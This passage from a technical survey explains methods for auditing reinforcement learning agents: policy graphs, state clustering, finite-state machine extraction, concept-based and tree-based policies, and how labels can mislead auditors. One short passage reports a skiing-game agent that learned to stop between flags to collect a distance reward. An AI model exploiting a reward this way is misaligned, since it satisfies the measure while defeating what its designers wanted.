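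A clustering algorithm called CLTree then forms the groups. It scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. The tree's cuts tend to fall at the edges of regions where real data are dense, and these regions become the groups. Readers can move up the tree to merge neighbouring groups and simplify the graph, or down it for more detail.

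CAPS recommends a height for the tree by finding the one, l, that makes this score as small as possible:

$$E(l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \lambda |C_l|.$$

C_l is the set of groups at height l. The first term, E, compares the mean value of each group with the value the graph predicts for it, and averages the squared errors. The prediction is the discounted mean value of the groups its arrows lead to. In the second term, Π(c) is the mix of actions in group c, and its entropy H is zero if the agent takes the same action throughout the group. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each group.

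Suppose one height gives six groups, with a value error of 0.9 and an average entropy of 0.5, and the next height gives eleven groups, with a value error of 0.5 and an average entropy of 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, so CAPS recommends eleven groups. If λ is 0.15, they are 2.3 and 2.45, so it recommends six. λ therefore controls how much detail the auditor sees, as ε does in APG Gen. Liu and colleagues define the predicted value without the current step's reward, so even a perfect graph has a value error wherever steps earn a reward.

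The first two terms count every group equally, however seldom the agent visits it, so CAPS, unlike the compression approach, doesn't discount rare situations. But a situation has to occur in the recording before it can form a group. If the robot meets a person in the aisle once in 10,000 steps, a 500-step recording has only about a 5% chance of including such a meeting. An auditor who cares about rare hazards would have to stage them and add the results to the recording.

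CAPS then labels the groups with user-supplied phrases and draws the arrows in nearly the same way as APG Gen.

### Critical groups and forced actions

CAPS labels a group of states critical if the policy's average entropy over those states is among the lowest, since low entropy means that the agent strongly prefers one action. An agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.11, while one that gives all three the same probability has an entropy of about 1.10. For agents whose policies do not give probabilities, CAPS uses the gap between the highest and lowest action values instead.

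This mark shows where the agent most strongly favors one action, which may not be where a mistake would do the most harm. If a car's policy gives braking and accelerating similar probabilities in front of a pedestrian, its entropy there is high, and CAPS may leave the group unmarked. A marked group may also be harmless, because Liu and colleagues mark the tenth of groups with the lowest entropy, however high that entropy is. They acknowledge that this proportion is arbitrary.

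The groups marked as critical are the starting points for "what if" questions. CAPS forces the agent to take a different action in one of these groups and then lets it follow its own policy again. The user sees how many steps the agent now needs to finish and how likely it is to fail.

These rollouts show the auditor how the rejected action would have turned out, which grouping by value discards. Sending the robot down the aisle, for example, would show why the detour is better. But a rollout doesn't show whether the network took those consequences into account. Of the two hallway agents, one walks towards the far end and the other walks towards a lamp that hangs there. If the auditor forces either of them to take a step back, it turns round and walks up the hallway again, two steps late. The rollouts are identical because the auditor has changed the action but hasn't moved the lamp.

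A second neural network, trained on around 100,000 samples of the agent's behaviour, predicts the probability of failure. The limit of 500 steps therefore applies to the graph but not to the failure probabilities on it.

### Reading the Mountain Car graph

Liu and colleagues' main example is Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, but its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. The state is the car's position and velocity.

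An auditor would start at the group labelled "At the bottom and Moving right slowly". Here the agent alternates between all three actions until the car has enough speed to climb high up the left slope. CAPS marks a critical group there, in which the agent very probably stops accelerating. The car then rolls back through the valley and up the right slope to the flag. For the group high on the left slope and moving left slowly, the graph shows a 100% probability of coasting, a 0% probability of failure and 47 steps to the end.

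Someone watching the car might well wonder whether driving away from the flag is a malfunction. The graph shows that it is part of the agent's routine.

The mixture of actions at the bottom of the graph also needs checking. It could mean that the agent chooses at random in each state, as its type of policy allows. It could also mean that the agent acts consistently but differently at different speeds, and that CAPS has grouped those speeds together. Running the policy many times from a single state would show which explanation is right. The coasting needs checking too, because accelerating left for longer would carry the car higher and give it more speed on the way down. An auditor could test Liu and colleagues' claim that the strategy is optimal by forcing the car to accelerate left where it now coasts and comparing the result with the 47 steps.

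Liu and colleagues suggest tracing the agent's path by following the most probable actions first. That gives a good first impression, but if a route has five arrows, each with a probability of 60%, the agent follows the whole route less than 8% of the time.

Their blackjack graph contains a possible fault. In blackjack, the player draws cards and tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. As Liu and colleagues read the graph, the agent takes another card whenever its hand is worth 16 or less. Standard strategy is to stop at 13 to 16 when the dealer's visible card is between 2 and 6, because the dealer is then more likely than usual to go over 21. The agent may never have learned this, or the recording may have included too few such hands to form their own group. The auditor can find out by repeatedly dealing the agent a 16 against a dealer's 6 and watching whether it takes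 another card.

### Other ways to group states

In 2016, Zahavy and co-workers studied agents that play Atari video games by having operators search a map of the network's internal features for clusters. Liu and colleagues object that this method requires a lot of manual work on the features and that the quality of the groups depends on that work. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, add that analysing the clusters by hand takes a long time. They also object to grouping states by action or value, as APG Gen and CAPS do, because people have no intuitive sense of what a state's value means and because explaining an action by a group that the action helped to define is circular.

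Their own method groups states by which features the policy relies on. A network assigns each state to a group and gives every feature an attention weight between 0 and 1. The method then partly replaces each feature with its value in a baseline state, usually the state in which the agent starts:

$$\hat{s} = g \odot s + (1-g) \odot s_{\text{base}}.$$

Here, s is the original state, g holds the attention weights, and ⊙ means the formula applies to each feature separately. A weight of 1 keeps the feature and a weight of 0 replaces it entirely. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy gives nearly the same action probabilities for the altered state as for the original, while a penalty keeps the weights as low as possible. Training also pushes states in the same group towards the same weights.

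In Mountain Car, the baseline is a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0. If the car is at position 0.1 with a velocity of 0.04, weights of 0 for position and 1 for velocity change the position to −0.5 and leave the velocity at 0.04. If the policy acts the same way before and after this intervention on the agent's input, the auditor has evidence that it was not relying on the position.

The baseline limits what the weights can reveal, though. In one Mountain Car group, both weights are zero. Bekkemoen and Langseth explain that the policy acts there much as it does at the start, so replacing the features loses nothing. A feature that never changes causes a worse problem. In the hallway with the lamp, the lamp's position is the same in every recorded state as in the baseline, so replacing it changes nothing. The penalty therefore drives its weight to zero, even for the agent that walks towards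 the lamp and responds to nothing else. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the lamp does not matter to that agent.

Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the method on five control tasks and games. Attention can add detail to the groups. In one group from Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes, the bird flaps to get past the second pipe but seems to use the first to judge its height. This surprised them, and an auditor could investigate it by moving only the first pipe. The groups are not clear-cut. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that each group is compact and far from the others, the method scored between 0.06 and 0.23. That was still the best or second-best result in every task among the seven sources of information they compared. They chose the number of groups by inspecting the results of several runs, and the method assumes a short list of features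 that the reader already understands.

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by the routes the agent takes. They treat the task as a network of states and give each step from s to s′ a length of −log f(s, s′), where f is the probability that the agent makes that step. The shortest path is then the most probable one. For example, two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 make a shorter path than one step with probability 0.5, because their product, 0.72, is more than 0.5. States with likely paths between them tend to share a group. Within each group, the method picks out "strategic states" that lie on many of the paths leading out.

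In a grid with four rooms, the method found the rooms almost exactly and picked the doorways as strategic states. Luss and colleagues contrast this with Abel and colleagues' four-group map of directions, whose groups they consider too scattered for a person to follow. An auditor can read the agent's next move from the map of directions. The map of rooms shows the agent's next destination but not its next move, because the agent moves in different directions from different squares in the same room.

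An agent also has to pass through a doorway to leave a room, whatever it is trying to reach. Calling the doorway an intermediate goal is an interpretation, since the method has access only to the probabilities of the agent's steps.

In larger tasks, the method covers only the states within a few moves of a chosen starting point. In a small version of Pac-Man, the limit was eight moves. With five possible actions at each move, the agent could reach 5⁸, or about 390,000, states, but many sequences of moves lead to the same state. Luss and colleagues report that the number grows as if there were two or three actions, which would give between 256 and about 6,600 states. The auditor gets a manageable local map but has to decide which starting points to examine.

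### Training the agent to be easier to summarise

All these methods leave the agent unchanged, and some agents are hard to summarise because they switch between actions in small, irregular regions of the state space. *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) changes the agent's training instead. It first trains the agent on abstract states, then clusters those states into larger groups that each correspond to a single action.

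Zhang, in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes the general idea of training an agent on a finite set of abstract states, which the designer creates by dividing up a continuous state space. In Mountain Car, for example, a designer could cut the position into steps of 0.1 and the velocity into steps of 0.01, which gives about 250 abstract states. The agent receives only the abstract state, so it has to act the same way throughout it.

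*ATA* starts from the observation that larger clusters go with more accurate graphs. If training makes the agent act uniformly over a wide region, a cluster can grow without mixing different actions, so this observation is compatible with the rule that coarser groups lose information. The paper reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than earlier methods, with competitive rewards. However, the agent may take the same action for different reasons, and a larger cluster is more likely to contain both of the delivery robot's detours. The method must also be in place before training, so it cannot help an auditor who receives a finished agent.

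### Agents with memory

The methods described so far group states by what the agent sees or by what the network computes from it. That isn't enough when the agent's next action depends on something it observed earlier. For example, a robot might hear "left" or "right" at the start of a corridor and have to turn that way at a junction two minutes later. The junction looks the same in both cases, so only the robot's memory distinguishes them. In a recurrent network, the usual kind of network with memory, that memory is a long list of numbers that changes at every step.

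Researchers summarise a trained agent with a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of memory states, a rule for which action to take in each, and a rule for moving to the next state when a new observation arrives. The robot's machine needs only three memory states, for "no instruction yet", "heard left" and "heard right".

Researchers typically extract a machine by running the agent and recording its memory, observation and action at every step. They then replace each recorded memory, which is a list of numbers, with one of a small number of codes, and tabulate which code follows which after each observation. The first table is often larger than necessary. For example, the robot's network might have separate codes for one second and two seconds after "left". If the robot would respond to any future observations in the same way from both, researchers can merge the two codes. Saulières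 lists the 2019 method of Koul and co-workers, and the 2021 revision by Danesh and co-workers, among the graphs that imitate a trained policy.

The same step also merges memories of different things, such as a shut door and an order to wait, if the robot behaves the same way after both. An auditor may therefore want to look at the larger table before simplifying it.

More recent work has connected extraction with formal verification, in which software or a mathematical proof establishes that a system has a given property. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts finite-state machines from recurrent policies for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. One of its two methods uses Alergia, an algorithm that learns machines from recorded sequences by merging histories with similar continuations. The other trains a network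 to encode the policy's memory. Both aim to match the original policy's decisions as closely as possible on sampled runs, and the machines they produce can choose between actions at random. The paper gives two reasons to expect success. A recurrent policy often has a smaller finite-state equivalent, and even difficult tasks often have a small machine that performs nearly as well as possible. The second reason is less helpful to an auditor than to an engineer, because a small machine that performs well may not behave like the agent being audited.

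*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that a recurrent network running on a computer with finite precision is a finite-state machine, because its memory can take only a finite number of values. The difficulty is finding a compact description of that machine. To do this, the paper groups memory states that lie close together or, for one type of network, gradually pushes soft transitions between states towards definite ones. It then proves properties of the extracted machines, but states that these proofs apply to the network only under additional conditions.

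A finding about an extracted machine may not be true of the network. For example, if the machine never turns right after hearing "left", the network may still do so after a sequence of observations that the recording did not contain. The owner could avoid this problem by running the machine in place of the network, though performance might drop and the abstraction would no longer be post-hoc.

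## How can an agent be built to decide through readable concepts?

If an owner replaces the original network with a machine extracted from it, whatever an auditor reads in the machine is true of the agent. Designers can aim for the same result from the start by building a concept-based policy, which predicts named, human-readable concepts and then chooses its action from those alone.

With k yes-or-no concepts, such as "Is the battery low?", the policy receives only the answers given by a network called the concept predictor:

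$$s \;\longrightarrow\; \big(c_1(s), \dots, c_k(s)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; a.$$

This structure helps an auditor locate a fault. Suppose the delivery robot drives at a person. If the predictor's output for "Is there a person in the aisle?" was "no", the robot failed to detect the person. If the output was "yes", the policy selected a bad action despite correct information. Raman and colleagues add that a person can correct a wrong output while the agent is running.

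### Choosing the concepts

Designers usually choose by hand which concepts a policy may use, train the policy on them, measure the reward and try again. Raman and colleagues automate the choice with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which selects up to k concepts from a larger set of candidates.

DRS judges a set of concepts by its abstraction error, which limits how much reward the agent can lose. In symbols, with D for the Q-distance, the largest difference between two states in the value of any one action:

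$$D(s,s') = \max_a \left|Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s',a)\right|, \qquad \epsilon(g) = \max_{g(s)=g(s')} D(s,s').$$

Here g(s) is the list of answers for state s, so the error comes from the worst pair of states that the concepts don't distinguish.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concepts with four squares in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. Each step that begins on an odd square earns 1, and the agent can stay or move either way. If its only concept is "Is the number even?", it can stay on odd squares and leave even ones. With a discount of 0.9, starting on an odd square is worth 10 and starting on an even one is worth 9, for an average of 9.5. If its only concept is "Is the number divisible by three?", it can't tell squares 1, 2 and 4 apart. Its best option is to keep moving until it reaches square 3, so it leaves square 1 even though staying there would earn more. The average drops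 to about 9.1.

A concept can be good for reward and still hide a reason. Suppose the delivery robot can be in three states:

| State | Value of the aisle | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the aisle | 2 | 6 |
| Low battery, aisle empty | 3 | 6 |
| Full battery, aisle empty | 8 | 6 |

The bank contains "person in the aisle", "battery low" and "clear to proceed", which is true only in the last state. If the robot may use just one concept, "person in the aisle" merges the two empty-aisle states, with an error of 5. "Battery low" gives an error of 6. "Clear to proceed" merges only the two states that call for a detour, with an error of 1, so DRS selects it. The auditor can read this concept but learns little from it beyond the robot's decision. If the robot may use two concepts, any pair separates all three states.

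DRS selects concepts by comparing pairs of states from recordings of an agent already trained in the ordinary way. A pair is separated if at least one selected concept has different answers in the two states. DRS looks for the concepts that minimize the total Q-distance of the unseparated pairs. The concepts must also separate at least three-quarters of the pairs in which the trained agent takes different actions, but DRS lowers this minimum if no selection can reach it.

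Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version of this problem yields the smallest possible abstraction error. In that version, a pair may count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance is separated too. They dropped this rule in their experiments because it was too restrictive and lowered the reward in one test task. Without it, DRS minimises a total rather than the worst case, so it may leave one pair of very different states merged if that lets it separate many moderately different pairs. An auditor looking for a rare hazard would want to check the largest Q-distance among the pairs still merged.

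### Why the best choice is hard to compute

Training a policy on every possible selection of concepts to find the best one is feasible only when there are few selections. A bank of 12 concepts with a budget of three allows 220 selections, but choosing 57 concepts from a bank of 228 allows about 10⁵⁴.

Raman and colleagues prove that finding the selection with the highest reward is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt one exists. They show that an efficient method for this problem could also efficiently solve an older one, weighted maximum coverage. In an example of the older problem, a city can afford k fire stations, each possible site covers certain districts, and the city must choose the sites that together cover the most residents.

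The proof turns this into a task for an agent. Each district becomes a pair of rooms, and the agent lands in one room at random. The correct move is left in one room of each pair and right in the other. A correct move earns a reward equal to the number of people in the district, and a wrong move earns nothing. Each fire station site becomes a concept that tells the two rooms apart, but only for the districts that the site covers. In a district with 100 residents, the agent earns 100 if a selected concept covers the district; otherwise it has to guess and earns 50 on average. The best k concepts therefore correspond to the best k sites.

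This result concerns the hardest cases, but in the experiments DRS took less than ten minutes in every environment, partly because agents encounter few combinations of concepts. In 200,000 steps of the video game Pong, Raman and colleagues observed only 1,951 distinct combinations of all 228 concepts.

### Results in five environments

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler ways of selecting concepts. One picks at random, and another picks the concepts whose answers split most evenly between yes and no. The third, a "greedy" method, considers each concept separately and picks those that leave the least spread in action values. In each environment, the policy could use a quarter of the available concepts.

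| Environment | Task | Gain over the best alternative, perfect predictors | Result with learned predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 159% | at least 58% better |
| MiniGrid | use a key to get through a door | 28% | best or near best |
| Pong | return a ball past an opponent's paddle | none | best or near best |
| Boxing | land punches on an opponent | 5% | best or near best |
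| Glucose | choose insulin doses for a simulated patient | 44% | not tested separately |

The percentages measure gains over other methods of selecting concepts, not over unrestricted networks, so a large gain may only mean that the other methods were poor.

Oddly, DRS did badly in Pong when every concept was correct and well when a network had to predict the concepts. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts work better under uncertainty. The policies using learned predictors also received a numerical score for each concept instead of a yes or no, which may have contributed, though the researchers did not test this. A score contains more information than a yes or no, and some of that information may be unrelated to the concept's name.

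A separate set of experiments varied the number of concepts and the accuracy of the predictors together. On a scale where 100 is the maximum reward, CartPole policies with two concepts never scored above 38, and policies with 85% accurate predictors never scored above 43. Policies with three concepts and 95% accurate predictors reached 77. At 95% accuracy, policies scored 93 in MiniGrid but did not perform well in Pong and Glucose. One reason may be that errors add up. If each predictor is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, three predictors are all right about 86% of the time, and 57 predictors are all right about 5% of the time.

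For a standard set of bird photographs, DRS chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that researchers had selected by hand. But the method that looks for evenly split answers also chose those 112, so this result is weak evidence for selecting concepts by their effect on decisions.

### Correcting concepts while the agent runs

To test whether good concepts make human corrections more useful, Raman and colleagues made the predictions perfectly accurate for a random half of the selected concepts. They had cut short the training of the predictors and policies in every environment except CartPole to leave more to correct. After the corrections, DRS scored 40% higher than the alternatives in CartPole, 87% higher in MiniGrid, 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% higher in Boxing.

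These figures again compare selection methods rather than the agent before and after correction. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS policy's reward by 7%, and correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%.

The experiment simulated the corrections, so it measured how much perfect corrections would help but didn't test whether people could make them. A real overseer would have to notice that an answer was wrong, know the right one and enter it before the agent acted. That might be possible when the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, but it isn't realistic for the speed of a falling pole, the kind of concept that the CartPole predictors most often got wrong.

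### When the inputs are readable but the rule is not

The policies in these experiments are neural networks. Their inputs have names, but the network uses learned weights to turn them into an action. In Pong, the policy has two layers of 256 units, and more than 80,000 weights connect the inputs and these layers.

With a small number of yes-or-no concepts, an auditor can check the policy without interpreting the network's weights. Three concepts have only eight combinations, so the auditor can feed each one to the network and record what it does, producing a complete table of the policy. But a quarter of the Pong bank is 57 concepts, which have 2⁵⁷, or about 10¹⁷, combinations. Testing them at one per second would take more than four billion years.

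Most of these combinations never occur, and the auditor could list the ones that do, but the list would miss unusual situations that are not in the recordings. The auditor can still rule out some direct influences on the policy. In MiniGrid, DRS selected no concept about the key's horizontal position, so a policy that receives only yes-or-no answers cannot react to that position directly. This is useful to know, but it does not show how the policy combines the other facts.

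### Policies written as trees

A decision tree has a readable decision rule as well as readable inputs. It applies a series of tests, each depending on the result of the one before, until it reaches an action. The usual way to build one is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, as the VIPER algorithm does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) points out that the tree can perform much worse than the network, and can be needlessly large because it copies quirks of the network's behaviour.

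Their own method trains the agent to build the tree. Suppose the delivery robot's battery charge and its distance from the nearest person are both scaled from 0 to 1. At the start of each decision, the policy has only the information that both numbers lie between 0 and 1. It can test whether the charge is at most 0.2. If it isn't, the lower limit for the charge rises to 0.2. The policy can then run another test or take an ordinary action, such as driving down the aisle. After an ordinary action, the limits reset. Each test carries a small penalty, which discourages the agent from running more tests than it needs.

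Because the policy depends only on these limits, a decision tree can reproduce its behavior exactly. Topin and colleagues extract that tree by following both possible answers to every question until each route ends in an action. A neural network learns the policy, and a helper network that estimates values during training may use the full state, but neither network is needed once the tree is extracted.

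They compared the method with VIPER on small tasks. In a seven-item version of PrereqWorld, both methods earned close to the maximum reward, but VIPER's trees were about six questions deep and the new method's were about four. PotholeWorld is a three-lane road on which one lane is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the others contain potholes. VIPER averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, and the best version of the new method averaged 49, with a tree nearly ten questions deep. Another version needed only about one question but earned 45.4, little more than the 45 an agent gets by always using the safe lane.

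The difference was clearest when Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the tree. An agent trained under the limit can learn to stay in the safe lane when its tree has too few questions to steer around the potholes. VIPER still trains its tree to imitate an expert that weaves between the potholes, so the tree hits them. A tree short enough to read may therefore need a different strategy from a more complicated agent's, and a method that imitates that agent won't find it.

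### Policies written as rules

A policy can also consist of logical rules. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced NUDGE, which uses such policies, in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. Under one of its rules, the agent goes right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right.

NUDGE can have several rules for one action, each for a different reason. The delivery robot could have one rule for taking the detour when a person is in the aisle and another for taking it when the battery is low. An auditor could then see which rule applied, whereas grouping states by action loses that information.

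The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a trained network to narrow the search. It starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules whose actions best match the network's. It then gives each rule a weight and adjusts the weights to increase the agent's reward. Delfosse and colleagues report that the resulting policies outperformed purely neural ones on two Atari games and three environments they designed.

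Before the rules apply, another component estimates the probability of each fact, such as whether an object is a key. The action then depends on a weighted combination of all the rules, so an auditor has to read the weights and probabilities along with the words. The search can also copy the network's mistakes into the rules, since a rule that reproduces a mistake will match the network well.

### How a tree exposed a shortcut in Pong

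*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents for nine Atari games that decide in several readable stages. The agent first gets a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the VIPER algorithm converts it into a decision tree. The tree is fitted after training, but when it replaces the network, it becomes the rule the agent follows.

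In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one moment of play and found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

The agent could rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with only a slight delay, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both positions during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which they think made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

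They tested this explanation by changing the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but still played normally. In another, it stopped moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, the scores of the tree-based agents fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks trained on the original game.

Researchers had used Pong for years, but nobody had noticed that the networks could not play when the opponent was hidden. Importance maps, a type of saliency map, did not reveal this problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks were using the right information.

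The evidence is stronger for the tree-based agents than for the deep networks. Delfosse and colleagues could read the tree's rule and then confirm its effect, but for the networks they had only the drop in score. Hiding the opponent also produces a screen that did not appear in training, which could itself lower the score. The stationary-opponent version is a useful second check because it breaks the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle but leaves both paddles visible.

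To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. This agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the original game, where scores run from −21 to 21, it averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could use the opponent's position. It won by returning vertical shots that were hard for the opponent to reach.

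This correction required a person who knew that the ball was what mattered. An algorithm such as DRS might not have made it. The ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated in the recordings, so they separate nearly the same pairs of states and the algorithm has little basis for choosing the ball.

The researchers also had unusually good conditions. Their agents got almost perfect information about the objects from the game's memory instead of recognising them on the screen. In a separate test, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and added errors of a few pixels to the positions. Scores stayed similar in every game except Kangaroo, but the agents in that test chose their actions with a network rather than a tree. The designers did the auditing themselves, and they read the path for a single state, which is much shorter than a whole tree. They mention shallower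 trees as a possible next step.

Readable concepts also make it easy to add rewards, with mixed results. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they rewarded it according to its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

### Should high-stakes agents be readable by construction?

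In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. They object that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. When the explanation looks wrong, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the fault is in the explanation or the model.

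The main example Rudin and colleagues give is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of it in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. Rudin and colleagues consider this inference a mistake, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They say that the role of race in COMPAS is still unclear, and that the system seems no more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables.

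Post-hoc summaries, such as a graph of a finished agent, leave performance intact because they don't change the agent's weights. An agent that has to act through a few concepts, by contrast, may lose information it needs. Post-hoc methods also work on agents already trained by someone else, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which concepts will matter.

Rudin and colleagues reply that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. For many problems, a large number of different models perform almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set:

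$$R = \{\, f : \text{Loss}(f) \le \text{Loss}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here f* is the best model, loss measures a model's errors, and ε is the extra loss that the user will accept. Simple models can often approximate complicated ones closely. If the set is large enough, it should contain some of these simple models, so the user can choose a readable one with almost no extra loss. Rudin and colleagues suggest a rough test of the set's size, which is to train several very different kinds of model. If all of them perform about equally well, the set is probably large. Rudin and colleagues also say that readable models are easier to debug, which can make them more accurate.

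But they accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be very small. This matters for concept-based policies because an auditor can list every case for three concepts but not for 57. Their evidence on accuracy also comes largely from tabular data and image classification. An agent makes a long series of decisions, and a small error can lead it into situations that were not in its training.

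### What readable policies cost in performance

In reinforcement learning experiments, how much performance an agent loses by deciding through readable concepts varies. Delfosse and colleagues found that their concept-based agents, without any human guidance, matched or beat deep networks in eight of nine Atari games and were slightly behind in the other. Human guidance sometimes lowered scores. In Boxing, where the deep networks averaged 90.3, the concept-based agents averaged 97.1 with the full set of concepts but 69.0 after people removed the ones they considered unimportant.

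The deep networks may have been a weak baseline. In Kangaroo, the same type of network scored 13,297 on an older version of the game but only 790 on the version used for the comparison, where the best concept-based agents scored 4,050. The newer version is harder, partly because it sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Still, matching a network that scores 790 does not show that an agent can be made readable without lowering its score.

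The 2026 results from Raman and colleagues suggest that how much reward an agent loses by deciding through concepts depends on the task. With three concepts and 95% accurate predictors, agents fell short of 93% of the maximum reward in both Pong and CartPole, while agents in MiniGrid reached that level with a larger set of concepts. Because the scores were measured against the highest possible reward, part of the shortfall may come from the training and not from the concepts.

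A designer who wants a readable decision rule, such as a decision tree, has to supply more of the useful concepts in advance. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and left only properties such as position, agents that chose actions with a network did noticeably worse in one game out of nine, while agents that used a decision tree did worse in six. A network can calculate how far the ball is from the paddle, but a tree that compares one number at a time cannot easily do so.

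## Do the labels on abstract states mean what they say?

An auditor who reads a policy graph or a list of concepts mostly reads names. Each name is a description that somebody attached to a group of states. It can be wrong, or leave out the fact that the agent responds to, even when the grouping predicts every action correctly.

### How CAPS words a label

CAPS clusters a short recording of the agent into groups and then labels them. The user supplies predicates, which are short statements that are true or false in any given state, such as "Moving right slowly". The user also sorts the predicates into sets whose members can't be true together, such as different speeds. Liu and colleagues then build each label as follows:

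1. Check every predicate in every recorded state of the group.
2. Keep the predicates that are true in more than a chosen share, β, of those states.
3. Join two of the remaining predicates with "or" if they come from the same set. Otherwise, calculate the correlation between them, and use "and" if it is above a second threshold and "or" if it isn't.

An earlier method, which Hayes and Shah published in 2017, keeps a predicate only if it is true in every state, so a single exception removes it. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three groups from the pole-balancing task, Cartpole. Slightly shortened, the labels were:

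| CAPS | Hayes and Shah |
|---|---|
| Pole upright; cart moving left or right; cart on the left or in the middle | No explanation |
| Pole upright or stabilising to the right; cart moving right; cart in the middle | Pole not falling left; cart moving right; cart in the middle |
| Pole upright or stabilising to the left; cart moving left; cart in the middle | Cart moving left |

CAPS always gives the auditor a label, but the label can have exceptions. In the last row, the older method would have kept "in the middle" if it had been true of every recorded state, so the cart was presumably somewhere else in at least one of them. The CAPS label doesn't show this exception.

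The label in the first row leaves out more because it uses "or". "Moving left or right" rules out only a cart that is standing still. Together with "on the left or in the middle", it allows four combinations of position and direction. A cart on the left could be heading for the end of the track or moving away from it, and the auditor can't tell from the label whether the group contains both cases.

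A cart can't move left in more than half of a group's states and also move right in more than half, so β must have been below one half for both predicates to appear in the label. A label can therefore include a predicate that is false in most of the group's states.

The correlation rule can also mislead, because it measures whether two predicates vary together, not how often both are true. Suppose β is 0.25 and a group from the delivery robot has 100 recorded states. "Person ahead" and "moving slowly" are both true in 30 states and both false in the other 70. Their correlation is 1, so CAPS joins them with "and", and the resulting phrase is false in 70 states. In another group of 100, "in the aisle" and "carrying a parcel" are each true in 90 states and true together in 81. Their correlation is zero, so CAPS joins them with "or", even though both are true in most states. A predicate that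 is true in every state is the clearest case for "and", but its correlation is undefined because it doesn't vary, so the software needs a separate rule for it.

Most of these problems would disappear if the graph listed, next to each label, how many states fit each combination of predicates.

### When the vocabulary has no word for it

The predicates aren't used to form the groups. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a poor choice of predicates can't make the graph less accurate. It also means that a test of action fidelity can't detect a poor choice.

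Liu and colleagues ask users for predicates about the aspects of the task that concern them, so the labels can only describe things that somebody already thought of. In the hallway example, one of the two agents walks towards a lamp. If the user writes predicates for "near the entrance", "halfway" and "near the exit", the labels on that agent's graph will all be true but won't mention the lamp.

A missing predicate sometimes results in two groups of states with the same label but different actions. For example, if the delivery robot's user writes predicates about location and battery charge but none about people, two groups may both be labeled "at the aisle, battery charged" even though the robot drives on in one and takes the detour in the other. An auditor who finds such a pair should look at the states themselves.

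A missing fact leaves no such trace if it coincides with a named one. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that agents learned to watch the paddle. A user who wrote predicates about the ball alone would get a graph in which the agent seems to follow the ball, and ordinary recordings would support that reading.

Leaving the opponent's paddle out of a concept-based policy's list of concepts, by contrast, should prevent the policy from reacting to the paddle, because the policy receives only the listed concepts. This holds only if each concept's output carries no information beyond what its name describes.

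### Labels written by language models

Writing predicates and labelling thousands of states takes a lot of work, so some developers use AI models to do it. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists concepts for a robot's task, such as whether an object is inside a container. A vision-language model then answers yes or no for each concept in each training image. A smaller network learns to give the same answers, and a decision tree uses them to choose the robot's next skill. On four real tasks, including heating bread and brewing coffee, the system had the best overall completion rates of the methods compared, but completing a task does not show that the concept labels are correct.

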